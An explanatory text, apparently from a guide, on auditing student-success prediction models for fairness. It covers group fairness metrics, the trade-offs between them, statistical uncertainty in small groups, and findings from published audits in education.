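Precision can differ between groups even when scores are calibrated within each group, because calibration concerns each score separately and precision combines everyone above the cut-off. If more of one group's flagged students are far above the cut-off, a larger share of them will fail. In a computed example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), with a calibrated score and a cut-off of 0.5, precision is 73.1% in the group with a base rate of 50% and 68.5% in the group with a base rate of 30%.

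All five measures compare groups, so they don't show whether the system treats similar students alike. To assess this, known as individual fairness, someone must first decide which students count as similar. Kizilcec and Lee note that this choice can itself be unfair.

### Matching the measure to the decision

When a flag leads to help, the main harm falls on the students the system misses. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, a guide to their auditing software, therefore recommend comparing missed people across groups when the intervention helps, and false alarms when it is expensive or could hurt. This suggests using equal opportunity for tutoring. But false alarms can also do harm there. Kizilcec and Lee warn that instructors may expect less of a flagged student and act in ways that lower the student's performance. If tutors see the flags, equalized odds is the safer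 measure.

Recall is less useful when a college can help very few students. Saleiro and colleagues describe a city that could support 150 people out of about 400,000 who had repeatedly gone through the criminal justice system. No method could have reached more than a small share of those who would reoffend, so the researchers looked at the people the model had not selected. Among them, 5.6% of African Americans and 3.5% of white people reoffended. A college with 50 tutoring places and 600 failing students could make the same comparison among the students it did not select.

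In admissions, a false alarm means rejecting someone who would have succeeded, so the false alarm rate matters most. A college can estimate it only from the students it admitted, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have done. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers statistical parity well suited to admissions where law or policy calls for admitting equal proportions across groups.

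For funding, the choice of measure depends on whether a flag gives students money or takes it away. With a small emergency fund, checking for equal precision shows whether grants are equally likely to go to students who would otherwise leave, whichever group they are in. Checking for equal opportunity shows whether the college misses a larger share of such students in one group than in another. If a high risk score could make a student lose a scholarship, the college should compare false alarm rates. Where staff read the score and make their own decision, they need calibration within groups, so that a score of 40% means the same risk in each group.

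### Why the measures conflict

A college usually can't have all of these at once. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 students fail. Suppose that 400 fail in a second group of 1,000, and that the system has the same precision and recall for both groups.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Students who fail | 200 | 400 |
| Failing students flagged | 150 | 300 |
| Students who succeed | 800 | 600 |
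| False alarms | 100 | 200 |
| Precision | 150 / 250 = 60% | 300 / 500 = 60% |
| Recall | 150 / 200 = 75% | 300 / 400 = 75% |
| False alarm rate | 100 / 800 = 12.5% | 200 / 600 = 33% |

Flagged students are equally likely to fail in both groups, and the system flags the same share of failing students in each. But students who will succeed are more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged in the second group as in the first.

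The false alarm rate (FAR) follows from the other three figures. In a group of *N* students with base rate *p*, *pN* students fail and the system flags recall × *pN* of them. For each of these correct flags there are (1 − precision) / precision false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − *p*)*N* students who succeed gives:

FAR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

For the first group this is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 12.5%. For the second it is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 33%. Only the first term differs. It is the number of students who fail for each one who succeeds, and the college can't change it by adjusting the model.

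The college could try to equalise a different pair of measures. The table shows what the second group's figures would then have to be if the first group's stayed the same.

| Measures equal in both groups | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 60% | 75% | 33% |
| Recall and false alarm rate | 80% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Precision and false alarm rate | 60% | 28% | 12.5% |

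In the second row, flagged students have an 80% risk of failing in one group and a 60% risk in the other. In the third, the system misses nearly three quarters of the failing students in the group where more students fail. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) states more generally that when base rates differ, two groups can have equal recall and equal precision, but only if their false alarm rates differ.

Chouldechova used this formula to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The company that makes COMPAS replied that the score's precision was the same for both groups. Both statements were true, which was possible because 51% of the black defendants in the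 data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, a system with equal precision for both groups cannot have both equal false alarm rates and equal recall, unless its flags are never wrong.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores instead of flags. They set three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for failing students in both groups, and the same average score for succeeding students in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

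A little algebra shows why. Let *x* be the average score of students who fail and *y* the average score of those who succeed, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. With base rates of 20% and 40%, this gives *x* + 4*y* = 1 and 2*x* + 3*y* = 2. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so every failing student must have a score of 100% and every succeeding student a score of 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The result applies to any method of scoring students, including the judgement of human advisers.

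Researchers disagree about whether unequal false alarm rates are unfair in themselves. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that these rates can mislead, because they depend on how risk is spread within a group. If 400 students with almost no risk joined the second group in the example, and all succeeded without being flagged, the group's false alarm rate would fall from 33% to 20%, although nothing would have changed for anyone else. The paper also shows that making predictions worse can equalise the rates. In its data on defendants, the rates for black and white people became equal only when the scores for black defendants were barely better than guessing (an AUC of 0.57), so the black defendants detained would have been chosen largely by chance rather than because they were the riskiest. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues, on philosophical grounds, against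 using equal false alarm rates as a measure of fairness.

A gap in false alarm rates therefore doesn't prove that a model is faulty, but being flagged may still harm the 200 wrongly flagged students in the second group. Auditors should report the gap alongside the base rates and check whether biased grading has affected those rates. A college that can't close the gap can still change what happens to flagged students.

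### What ABROCA measures and hides

The measures so far, apart from calibration, depend on the cut-off. Many researchers in learning analytics prefer a measure that covers every cut-off. As the cut-off falls, recall and the false alarm rate both rise from 0% to 100%. An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate, and AUC is the area under it. ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, is the area between the curves of two groups.

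ABROCA can reveal differences that a comparison of AUCs misses. Suppose one group's curve is on average 0.1 higher over the left half of the graph, and the other group's is higher by the same average amount over the right half. The difference between the AUCs is 0, but ABROCA adds the two areas between the curves, each 0.5 × 0.1, for a total of 0.1.

ABROCA doesn't show which group the model works worse for, because it ignores which curve is higher. It also gives equal weight to cut-offs that no college would use, such as one that flags 90% of the students who succeed. Finally, it compares the groups' recall at equal false alarm rates, but the same cut-off may give them different rates. Two groups can have identical curves, and so an ABROCA of 0, while the college's cut-off gives one group a false alarm rate of 10% and a recall of 50%, and the other a false alarm rate of 25% and a recall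 of 70%.

ABROCA also tends to show bias where there is none. An area can't be negative, so chance differences between the curves add to the total whichever group they favour. The difference between two AUCs is less prone to this, because chance makes it positive in some samples and negative in others.

Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, measured the problem by simulating students in two groups of equal size, with a true AUC of 0.8 in both. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

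| Students in the test set | Median ABROCA with no true difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 100 test students, 97.5% of the simulated values were above about 0.03, so a researcher could easily conclude that a fair model was biased. The values were inflated more when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, and most when both did, which is common in dropout prediction. When the groups' true AUCs were far apart, ABROCA was close to the difference between them. ABROCA is therefore least dependable when the AUCs are similar, which is also when it could add most to a simple comparison of the two.

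An auditor can check whether chance explains an ABROCA value by using a test from *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025). The auditor shuffles the group labels among the test students many times and recalculates ABROCA after each shuffle. Shuffling breaks any link between group and error, so the shuffled values show what chance alone produces. If fewer than 5% of them exceed the real value, chance is an unlikely explanation.

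The test prevents many false findings of bias, but it often misses real bias. In Borchers's simulations, a test set of 1,000 students in two equal groups gave an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC difference of 0.1. The same chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 usually required well over 2,000 students, and unequal groups or outcomes made detection much less likely. Test sets in higher education rarely exceed 2,000 students, so many published findings of "no bias" may come from studies that were simply too small to detect it. Borchers suggests combining data from several institutions, which increases the sample size but may hide bias at one of them.

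### How far chance can move an estimate

Small groups cause the same difficulty with simpler measures. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of wrongly flagging each succeeding student, whatever their group, and one group has 20 succeeding students. An auditor would expect four false alarms but might well see two or six. The standard error, a measure of this chance variation, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20), or 0.089. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, or about 17 percentage points either way. The group's measured false alarm rate could therefore easily be 5% (one student) or 35% (seven students).

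With 2,000 students who succeed, the estimate would vary by less than 2 percentage points either way. Halving the variation takes four times as many students. The variation depends on the number of students with the relevant outcome, which can be much smaller than the group. If only five students in a group of 25 fail, each one the model misses lowers the group's recall by 20 percentage points.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If auditors calculated a 95% interval for each of many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Newcombe's hybrid score method combines the intervals for two groups' shares into one for the difference between them, and it remains dependable in fairly small groups. Suppose a system wrongly flags four of 20 succeeding students in one group (20%) and 50 of 400 in another (12.5%). The difference is 7.5 points, with a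 Newcombe interval from about −5 to +29 points. The true gap could be zero, slightly in the small group's favour, or very large and to its disadvantage.

AUC is not a proportion, so auditors usually use bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in an AUC difference. A computer draws students at random from the test data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. It repeats this thousands of times and calculates the AUC difference for each sample. The range that covers the middle 95% of these differences is a simple 95% confidence interval.

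### Simulations of a model with no bias

*Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) is the most thorough study of this problem in learning analytics. The researchers simulated models that treat two groups identically, so any measured difference had to come from chance. The smaller group had 10 to 400 members in a dataset of 1,000, or 10 to 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. They also varied the share of students with the positive outcome (5% to 40%) and the error rate (10% to 90%).

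To simulate errors, they reversed each student's true outcome with the same probability in both groups. For AUC, they drew risk scores from the same pair of bell curves for both groups, spaced to give an overall AUC of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. They ran every combination 100 times and reported the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers the middle 90% of results.

Group size mattered most. In one set of runs, 30% of students had the positive outcome and the model was wrong about 10% of students in both groups. With 10 students in the smaller group, the difference in false positive rates ranged from −11.5 to +18.8 points. In this study's example, completing the course is the positive outcome, so a false positive is a student the model wrongly predicted would complete it. The range is wide because only seven of the 10 students have the negative outcome, so two errors among them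 produce a rate of 29% and no errors produce a rate of 0%. Some researchers include a group in an audit if it has at least 10 students, but these results suggest that this minimum is far too low.

Class balance, the share of students with each outcome, also changed the results. The table shows AUC differences for a group of 10 in a dataset of 1,000, where the true difference is always 0.

| Share with the positive outcome, both groups | Overall AUC | Middle 90% of measured differences |
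|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | −0.56 to +0.40 |
| 40% | 0.6 | −0.23 to +0.29 |
| 10% | 0.9 | −0.34 to +0.12 |

When only one student in a group of 10 has the positive outcome, the group's AUC depends entirely on where the model ranks that student. The share of students with the positive outcome affected the range more in the small group than among the others. With an overall AUC of 0.6, the range was −0.60 to +0.42 when that share was 10% in the small group and 40% among the others, and −0.39 to +0.28 when the shares were reversed.

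The error rate had a less consistent effect. A less accurate model gave more variable AUC differences, as the first and third rows show, but higher error rates did not reliably widen the range for false positives or false negatives. The third row is also lopsided because an AUC can't exceed 1. Chance can push a small group's AUC far below 0.9 but only slightly above it. An auditor could mistake this for bias against the group.

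False positive rates, false negative rates, AUC, precision and recall all varied more in smaller groups. However, they responded differently to class balance and error rate, so Choi and colleagues recommend using at least two metrics.

They then applied confidence intervals to real records of 3,630 students, 2,381 women and 1,249 men. About 70% of the women and 44% of the men had graduated, and the rest had dropped out. The researchers trained a logistic regression on 70% of the students and tested it on the other 30%. The model used seven background details, such as earlier grades, parents' jobs and whether the student had a scholarship.

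| | Women | Men | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dropouts missed | 67.9% | 61.6% | 6.3 points | −2.8 to +15.3 points |
| AUC | 0.722 | 0.690 | 0.032 | −0.004 to +0.069 |

The first interval comes from Newcombe's method and the second from 10,000 bootstrap samples. The model ranks women by dropout risk slightly more accurately than it ranks men, but it misses a larger share of the women who drop out, perhaps because most women graduate and the model therefore tends to predict that they will.

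Both intervals include 0, so neither difference is clear evidence of bias. They don't show that the model is fair either, because the first interval also includes a gap of 15 points, which is large enough to matter to a college. The AUC interval may be too narrow, because each bootstrap sample had 3,630 students, the size of the whole dataset, while the test set had only about 1,090.

Choi and colleagues prefer intervals to p-values for this reason. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if there were no true difference. In a small group, it will often be high even when the model is biased, and readers may take that as proof of fairness. An interval shows how large the bias could be.

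The advice to use bootstrapping when a college can't collect more data should be limited, because resampling cannot add information about students who are not in the sample. If a group has four succeeding students and the system flagged none of them, every bootstrap sample will give a false alarm rate of 0%, and the interval will have zero width, as if the rate were certain. Newcombe's method avoids this problem. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for auditing models, uses one of Newcombe's methods for AUC as well when a group has 50 members or fewer, because the usual formula performs very poorly at that size.

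### An audit procedure

A college can combine these points in one audit:

1. Decide what a flag will lead to, and choose at least two measures that suit that decision.
2. Choose the groups to compare and the largest acceptable gap before looking at any results.
3. Count the students who failed and who succeeded in each group of the test set.
4. Calculate the measures at the cut-off the college will use, with a confidence interval for each difference.
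5. Repeat this for intersecting groups and for students whose group is unknown.
6. Apply the same measures to the college's current way of choosing whom to help.
7. Report the gaps, intervals and counts, and repeat the audit for later cohorts.

The acceptable gap between groups depends on the stakes. It can be wider when a prediction prompts a friendly email than when it could lead a student to lose a scholarship. If the limit is 5 points, an interval from −2 to +3 is within it and one from 7 to 15 exceeds it. An interval from −5 to +29 is inconclusive and should be reported that way.

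Comparing a biased model with current practice matters because current practice may be worse. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model for an HIV clinic trying to stop patients dropping out of care. Among the patients the model did not select, 8.9% of men and 5.7% of women dropped out. With rules based on clinicians' judgement, the figures were 10% and 6.4%, so the model had lower rates for both groups and a slightly smaller gap between them.

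Step 5 is the hardest. Comparing men with women, and then one ethnic group with another, can miss a bias that affects particular combinations of gender and ethnicity. Suppose each group below has 100 students who succeed.

| False alarms | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group X | 10 | 30 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Ethnic group Y | 30 | 10 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Both | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

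A model can have a false alarm rate of 20% for each sex and each ethnic group, yet give women in one ethnic group three times as many false alarms as men in that group. In *Invisible Inequalities*, Mirsch, Strube and Leicht-Scholten (2025) use three case studies of AI in education to argue that audits of one attribute at a time miss such differences. They want auditors to look at students' circumstances as well as the numbers.

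Combining student characteristics quickly produces small groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, three age bands and a yes-or-no record of disability make 60 groups, so a test set of 1,000 students has an average of about 17 in each. Even if the model treated every group alike, about three of 60 comparisons with 95% intervals would suggest a difference by chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that auditors who ignore this random variation both report it as bias and miss small but real gaps in large groups. It offers a test that adapts to each group's size.

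*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. If a 12-point gap has an interval from 4 to 20, the measure counts 4 points. If the interval includes 0, it counts nothing. This stops tiny groups from dominating an audit, but it also gives many of them a score of 0 only because they are tiny. An auditor should list those groups as untested. Interviews or reviews of individual cases may reveal more about them than any statistic.

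Some students will have no recorded group. Google's training page *Fairness* gives the example of an admissions dataset that records a group only for the few students who chose to identify themselves. Those students may differ from the rest, so leaving the others out can hide or create a bias. The first step is to treat "unknown" as its own group, although its results may be very uncertain. McConvey and colleagues estimated a true positive rate (the share of actual positive cases that the model identified) of 67% for 42 Ontario college students of unknown gender, with an interval from 44% to 88%. This interval reflects only chance in the choice of test students, not how the model might change if the college retrained it.

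The auditor can also calculate the highest and lowest possible false alarm rates for a group when some students did not state theirs. Suppose 40 students known to belong to group X succeeded, and the system had flagged eight of them, a false alarm rate of 20%. Another 20 students who succeeded did not state their group, and the system had flagged six of them. If only those six belong to group X, its rate is 14 / 46, or 30%. If only the other 14 belong to it, the rate is 8 / 54, or 15%. If a conclusion holds at both ends of this range, the missing group data doesn't affect it.

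Otherwise the college needs to collect more information. Choi and colleagues point out that gathering more data about marginalised students can mean more surveillance and less privacy for them. Some communities also have good reason to distrust institutions that ask for data, given past abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. Guessing students' groups from their names or addresses would misclassify some students and override the choice of those who declined to say.

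A college can often get more from the records it already has by combining several years of results, as long as the model and the courses have not changed much. If it asks students for more information, it should make answering voluntary, explain that the purpose is to check for bias, and keep the answers away from the staff who act on flags. A published table showing that all three students in a group failed would reveal each student's result to anyone who knows them, so the college should combine such figures with others before publishing them and keep the full counts for the auditor.

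## What audits of student predictions have found

Researchers who audit student predictions usually find some difference in errors between groups. The size and even the direction of this difference can change with the measure, the cut-off and the data. The results of two of the largest audits appear to conflict on whether models overestimate or underestimate the risk that Black students will fail.

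### Degree predictions from a national survey

Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, used a national survey that followed American students who were in 10th grade in 2002. Among those who went on to a four-year college, they predicted who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of their expected high school graduation. The 27 inputs included demographic details, grades and features of the high school. The researchers tried four kinds of model on 30 random splits of the data. Accuracy averaged 77% and did not differ significantly between model types.

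The paper counts earning a degree as the positive outcome, so its "false negatives" are students who were predicted not to earn a degree but did, and its "false positives" are students who were predicted to earn one but didn't. The table shows the results for a random forest. The last row follows from the other three.

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (no degree) | 44% | 37% | 28% | 27% |
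| False alarm rate | 19% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| Share of failing students missed | 33% | 28% | 65% | 73% |
| Precision | 74% | 66% | 53% | 63% |

The model wrongly predicted that some students who graduated would not. Black and Hispanic graduates were at least three times as likely as Asian graduates to get this false alarm, and over one and a half times as likely as white graduates. The opposite error mainly affected white and Asian students. Among students who did not graduate, the model missed about two thirds of the white students and nearly three quarters of the Asian students.

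In Gándara and colleagues' study of such models, roughly a quarter of the predictions were wrong in every group, but the kind of error differed. A flagged Black student was also more likely than a flagged white student to leave without a degree. These figures support a narrower claim than the study's conclusion that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students.

The researchers then tested four ways of reducing the gaps. Reweighting, which gives more influence to combinations of group and outcome that are rare in the training data, hardly helped. Altering the other inputs so that they revealed less about race worked better, especially for Black students. The most effective method was exponentiated gradient reduction, which trains the model repeatedly under a fairness constraint and changes the weights of the training examples each time. It narrowed the gaps on all four of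 the study's fairness measures, though more for Hispanic than for Black students. The last method, which trains a second model to correct the first, reduced the gaps in errors and raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. Fairness constraints normally reduce accuracy somewhat, so a gain that large should be checked for leakage.

None of the four methods removed the gaps. Each required the researchers to divide students into two categories, with white and Asian students in one and everyone else in the other, so the methods could not target differences within either category.

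In *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, Gándara and Anahideh (2025) report slightly different error rates for some groups but the same pattern. They found that building fairness into the training cut the false alarm rate for Hispanic students from 21% to about 2%. That would be a clear gain in admissions, but it could be a loss in an early warning system, because a model can also avoid false alarms by flagging very few students. The figure therefore means little without the share of failing students the model missed.

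These students were due to leave high school in 2004. Because the data were split at random, each model was tested on the same generation it had learned from. The gaps in a college's current system could be larger or smaller.

### Course and degree predictions in Virginia

Bird and colleagues audited their two models for Virginia's community colleges. One predicts whether a student will earn a C or better in a course, and the other predicts whether a student will earn a credential within six years. They tested the first on 754,209 course enrolments from 2019 and the second on 62,618 students. Neither model used race as an input. They counted a student as at risk if the student's predicted chance of success was below the average success rate in the training data.

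| | Course: white | Course: Black | Degree: white | Degree: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 31% | 61% | 78% |
| False alarm rate | 14% | 21% | 20% | 36% |
| Share of failing students missed | 48% | 40% | 16% | 9% |
| Precision | 49% | 56% | 87% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The false alarm rates here are calculated from the published base rates, precision and recall. As in the national survey, the models raise more false alarms among Black students who succeed and miss fewer of those who fail. Yet Bird and colleagues conclude that these models would deprive Black students of support.

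In the course model, Black students failed more often than white students with the same predicted score at nearly every point on the scale, so the score understated their risk. If a college flagged the 30% of enrolments with the lowest predicted success, 47.2% of the flagged Black students would succeed, compared with 53.8% of the flagged white students. Some white students would therefore get help while Black students at higher risk, with predicted scores just above the cut-off, would not.

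A model can produce more false alarms for a group and still understate that group's risk. Suppose, for example, that a system gives each student a high or low score and flags those with high scores. Groups A and B each have 1,000 students.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 100 students, 50 fail (50%) | 300 students, 180 fail (60%) |
| Low score | 900 students, 90 fail (10%) | 700 students, 105 fail (15%) |
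| False alarm rate | 50 / 860 = 6% | 120 / 715 = 17% |
| Share of failing students missed | 90 / 140 = 64% | 105 / 285 = 37% |

Group B has nearly three times the false alarm rate of group A because more of its students have high scores. But at either score, students in group B are more likely to fail than those in group A. The two audits are therefore compatible. The false alarm rate is calculated across all students who succeed, while Bird and colleagues asked which students should get the last few places on a list.

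To estimate how many Black students missed out on support, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They removed the flagged white student with the best predicted chance of success, added the unflagged Black student with the worst, and repeated the swap until flagged students in both groups succeeded at the same rate. When the course model flagged the riskiest tenth of students, the swaps raised the share of Black students on the list from 14.1% to 17.3% of all Black students. The original model would therefore have left 32 of every 1,000 Black students without support that the fairer list would have given them. The fairer list had 23% more Black students and 14% fewer white students.

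This simulation may overstate the loss. It equalises the average success rates of the two flagged groups, but these rates can differ even when every score is correct, if one group's flagged students are further from the cut-off. Comparing students with equal scores shows that much of the problem in the course model is real. The evidence is weaker for the degree model, because Black and white students with the same low or medium score had similar results.

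The size of the bias in the degree model also depended heavily on the cut-off. When the bottom half of students were flagged, the fairer list had only 4.4% more Black students. When the bottom tenth were flagged, the bias was nearly four times as large. In the 2025 journal version, Bird and colleagues report that it was more than five times as large, and that the course model's bias was instead smaller in the bottom tenth.

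One reason is that a score can be misleading in one part of its range and reliable in another. Another may be how the simulation works. Almost nobody at the bottom of the degree model's scale earns a credential. When the lowest 30% were flagged, 4.1% of the flagged white students and 3.4% of the flagged Black students earned one. Where risk barely changes from one student to the next, each swap hardly moves the averages, so closing a gap of less than one percentage point can take many swaps.

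Bird and colleagues also tried giving the models information about race. This reduced the bias in the course model without any meaningful loss of accuracy, but slightly increased it in the degree model. For the degree prediction, training separate models for Black and white students increased the bias much more at most cut-offs. A remedy that works for one prediction therefore can't be assumed to work for another, even when the same team builds both models from the same college records.

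### Four models of what students know

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audited four deep knowledge tracing models, which predict students' next answers, in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*. They trained the models on 15.9 million mathematics answers from 118,971 students of Eedi, an online learning platform, and on 166,875 assignment submissions from 19,822 Open University students.

In the Eedi data, the researchers compared students eligible for free school meals or the pupil premium, both common signs of poverty in Britain, with other students. Predictions were less accurate for the poorer students, whose AUC was 0.018 to 0.023 lower. ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves, was 0.018 for three models and 0.023 for the fourth. Gender made almost no difference, with ABROCA values of at most 0.004. In the Open University data, predictions were less accurate for women, with ABROCA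 values of 0.015 to 0.019, while living in a deprived area made no detectable difference. The gender gap remained statistically significant in three of the four models after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

An AUC gap of 0.023 is small. Out of 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model would order about two fewer correctly for poorer students. ABROCA values this small could be due to chance in a small test set, but this comparison used more than a million answers from 6,787 students. The researchers shuffled the group labels 200 times and never got a value as large as the real one.

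The difference looks bigger at a fixed cut-off. When the models predicted a correct answer for any probability above 50%, either the false alarm rate or the share of wrong answers missed differed by about 9 percentage points between poorer and other students. Some of that gap reflects how often each group answered correctly, which was 53% of the time for poorer students and 60% for the others. Dang and colleagues do not claim that the gaps harm students. To show harm, researchers would have to find out how often the gaps led a tutoring program to give students the wrong exercises.

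The gap was also larger than average in some topics. For the model with the largest overall gap, the researchers calculated ABROCA separately for 195 mathematical skills. The median was 0.029, compared with 0.018 from chance alone at these sample sizes, and the highest was 0.122. At most 39 skills had a gap that chance would not readily explain.

That model, AKT, was also the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.807 on Eedi compared with 0.757 to 0.765 for the others. Unlike them, it learns how difficult each question is. When the researchers removed this feature, the AUC fell to 0.766 and ABROCA to 0.018. AKT raised the overall AUC by at least 0.042 over the other models and widened the gap by only 0.005, so poorer students probably got better predictions from it too. Going back to an older model, which the researchers suggest as one response to a failed audit, would then make the groups more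 equal by making predictions worse for both.

The choice of label mattered as much as the choice of model. Dang and colleagues counted an Open University assignment as successful if it scored at least 70, because about 96% of submissions reach the official pass mark of 40. With a threshold of 40, the gender gap roughly doubled and a gap by area deprivation appeared. With a threshold of 60, the gender gap was no longer statistically significant.

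They also tested two remedies, reweighting and adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the student's group from the main model's internal calculations, and the main model is trained to prevent this. ABROCA changed by no more than 0.0015 in every case except AKT on the Open University data, where adversarial training cut the gender ABROCA from 0.019 to 0.004 but also cut the AUC from 0.839 to 0.711.

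### Disability, language and rural students

In a 2023 review for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee found that most research on algorithmic bias in education concerns race and gender in the United States. Evidence on other groups often comes from one or two studies.

There is a little more evidence on bias by native language. Of the four studies identified, three reported bias against non-native speakers, although all four concerned tasks in which language is central, such as essay writing and speaking. In one case, software that marked essays for the Test of English as a Foreign Language gave native speakers of Arabic, Hindi and Spanish lower scores than human markers did, relative to students from other countries. The test's developer had replaced one of two human markers with the software. After the finding, the developer brought in a second person whenever the software and the first marker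 disagreed substantially, and discarded the software's score if the two people agreed.

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* describes an audit of three models that update a student's dropout risk during an online session. All three treated students unevenly by first language, parents' education, gender and home literacy environment. Oversampling smaller groups or building separate models did not reduce the bias, and for some groups may have increased it.

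Baker and colleagues found two studies on disability. A system for assessing spoken English was less accurate for people with a speech impairment, and a system for predicting course results had systematic errors for students who had declared a disability. Dang and colleagues found no disability gap in the Open University data, but their test set included only 327 students with a recorded disability, so they could easily have missed a modest gap.

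The clearest case of a model failing to transfer between groups involves rural students. Ocumpaugh and Heffernan built detectors that infer whether a student is bored, confused, frustrated or engaged from their actions in learning software. According to Baker and colleagues, detectors trained on urban students worked less well for rural students than for other urban students, and detectors trained on rural students likewise worked less well for urban students. A single detector trained on urban, suburban and rural students together worked worse for all three groups than detectors trained on each group separately.

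Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) found much less difficulty with a similar emotion detector. They used a year of records from 69,174 students on an online mathematics platform and grouped the students by demographics and platform use. Models trained on one group worked about as well on the others, and separate models for each group were only slightly better than a general one. The earlier study used different groups, so the two results don't directly conflict, but this one shows that emotion detectors can transfer between groups.

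Other studies have also found little bias. Baker and colleagues report that models of classroom discussion worked equally well in urban and rural schools, and that two European studies found only small gender differences. Dang and colleagues cite an audit of Bayesian knowledge tracing that found nearly equal accuracy across demographic groups. Another audit of that method compared students of different reading ability and found a small gap overall but much larger gaps for individual skills.

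More recent American studies tend to report smaller effects of race than earlier ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that researchers may once have left small effects unpublished, or that they now study a wider range of settings. Some models are less accurate for women and others for men. Results on family income are more consistent. Four of five American studies found that models worked less well for poorer students, as they did on Eedi, and the fifth, on essay marking, found no difference.

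Baker and colleagues found only one study of students with relatives in the military, and few of indigenous students, often because the samples were too small. They found none on religion, sexual orientation, transgender students, the children of migrant workers or most specific disabilities. They also listed age as unstudied, but Dang and colleagues have since tested it. AKT's predictions were more accurate for children under 13 than for students aged 16 and over, by 1.7 points of AUC.

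### Why errors differ between groups

Different base rates can produce a gap in false alarms without any fault in the model. In the national survey, a model with equal precision and recall for both groups would have had twice the false alarm rate for Black students as for white students. The actual ratio was about 1.6. Gándara and colleagues link the base rates themselves to inequality, citing unequal school funding, harsher discipline and lower family wealth as reasons why fewer Black and Hispanic students graduate.

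Bias is often attributed to **unequal data**, usually meaning that the training records contain too few students from a minority. The large audits offer little support for this explanation. Bird and colleagues cut the number of non-Black students in their training data to match the number of Black students, and the bias did not fall. Reweighting had little effect on bias in the national survey and no measurable effect in the knowledge tracing audit. But all these groups had hundreds or thousands of members, so scarcity may still matter for much smaller groups.

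Student groups can differ in the length of their records as well as the number. Black students in Virginia were more likely than white students to have enrolled for only one term (17% more likely in the course data and 25% in the degree data), so the models more often had no earlier college grades for them. Bird and colleagues found more than twice as much bias among first-term students as among returning students. This is good evidence that short records cause part of the bias, although some bias remained among returning students.

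**Weaker predictors** are inputs that predict outcomes less accurately for one group than for another. When Bird and colleagues trained a degree model only on Black students, its AUC on its own training data was 0.860, compared with 0.885 for a model trained only on white students. Because each group had its own model, the gap can't come from white students outnumbering Black students in the training data. They conclude that the colleges' existing records predict Black students' success less well, and suggest adding high school transcripts or surveys of new students. AUC also depends on how widely risk varies within a group, so weaker records may not explain the whole gap. Gándara and Anahideh note that college entrance exams predict performance better for white and Asian students, and that models often lack data on factors such as family support and how welcome students feel on campus.

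**Different behaviour** means that the same recorded action has a different meaning in another group. This could explain why emotion detectors did not transfer between urban and rural students, and especially why adding more kinds of student to the training data made the detectors worse. A related idea is that groups choose different courses, so "success" means different things for each. Bird and colleagues tested this by building separate models for the five most popular courses and the five most popular degree programmes, but the bias did not generally shrink.

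**Biased or inconsistent labels** can affect a model before training begins. *The Importance of Socio-Cultural Differences for Annotating and Detecting the Affective States* (2019) compared experts from the United States and Turkey who labelled the emotions of the same students. The American experts agreed with each other but rather poorly with the Turkish ones. For boredom during lessons, detectors trained on the Turkish labels had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.86 to 0.88, while those trained on the American labels scored 0.59 to 0.67. For satisfaction, the American labels gave the higher scores. The study shows that a detector learns one culture's reading of a student's face and behaviour, but it doesn't show which experts were right.

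Outcome labels can also be missing in a non-random way, such as when a college has course results only for the students it let into the course. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* found that these missing results nearly doubled the error in predicting performance in English but had almost no effect in mathematics.

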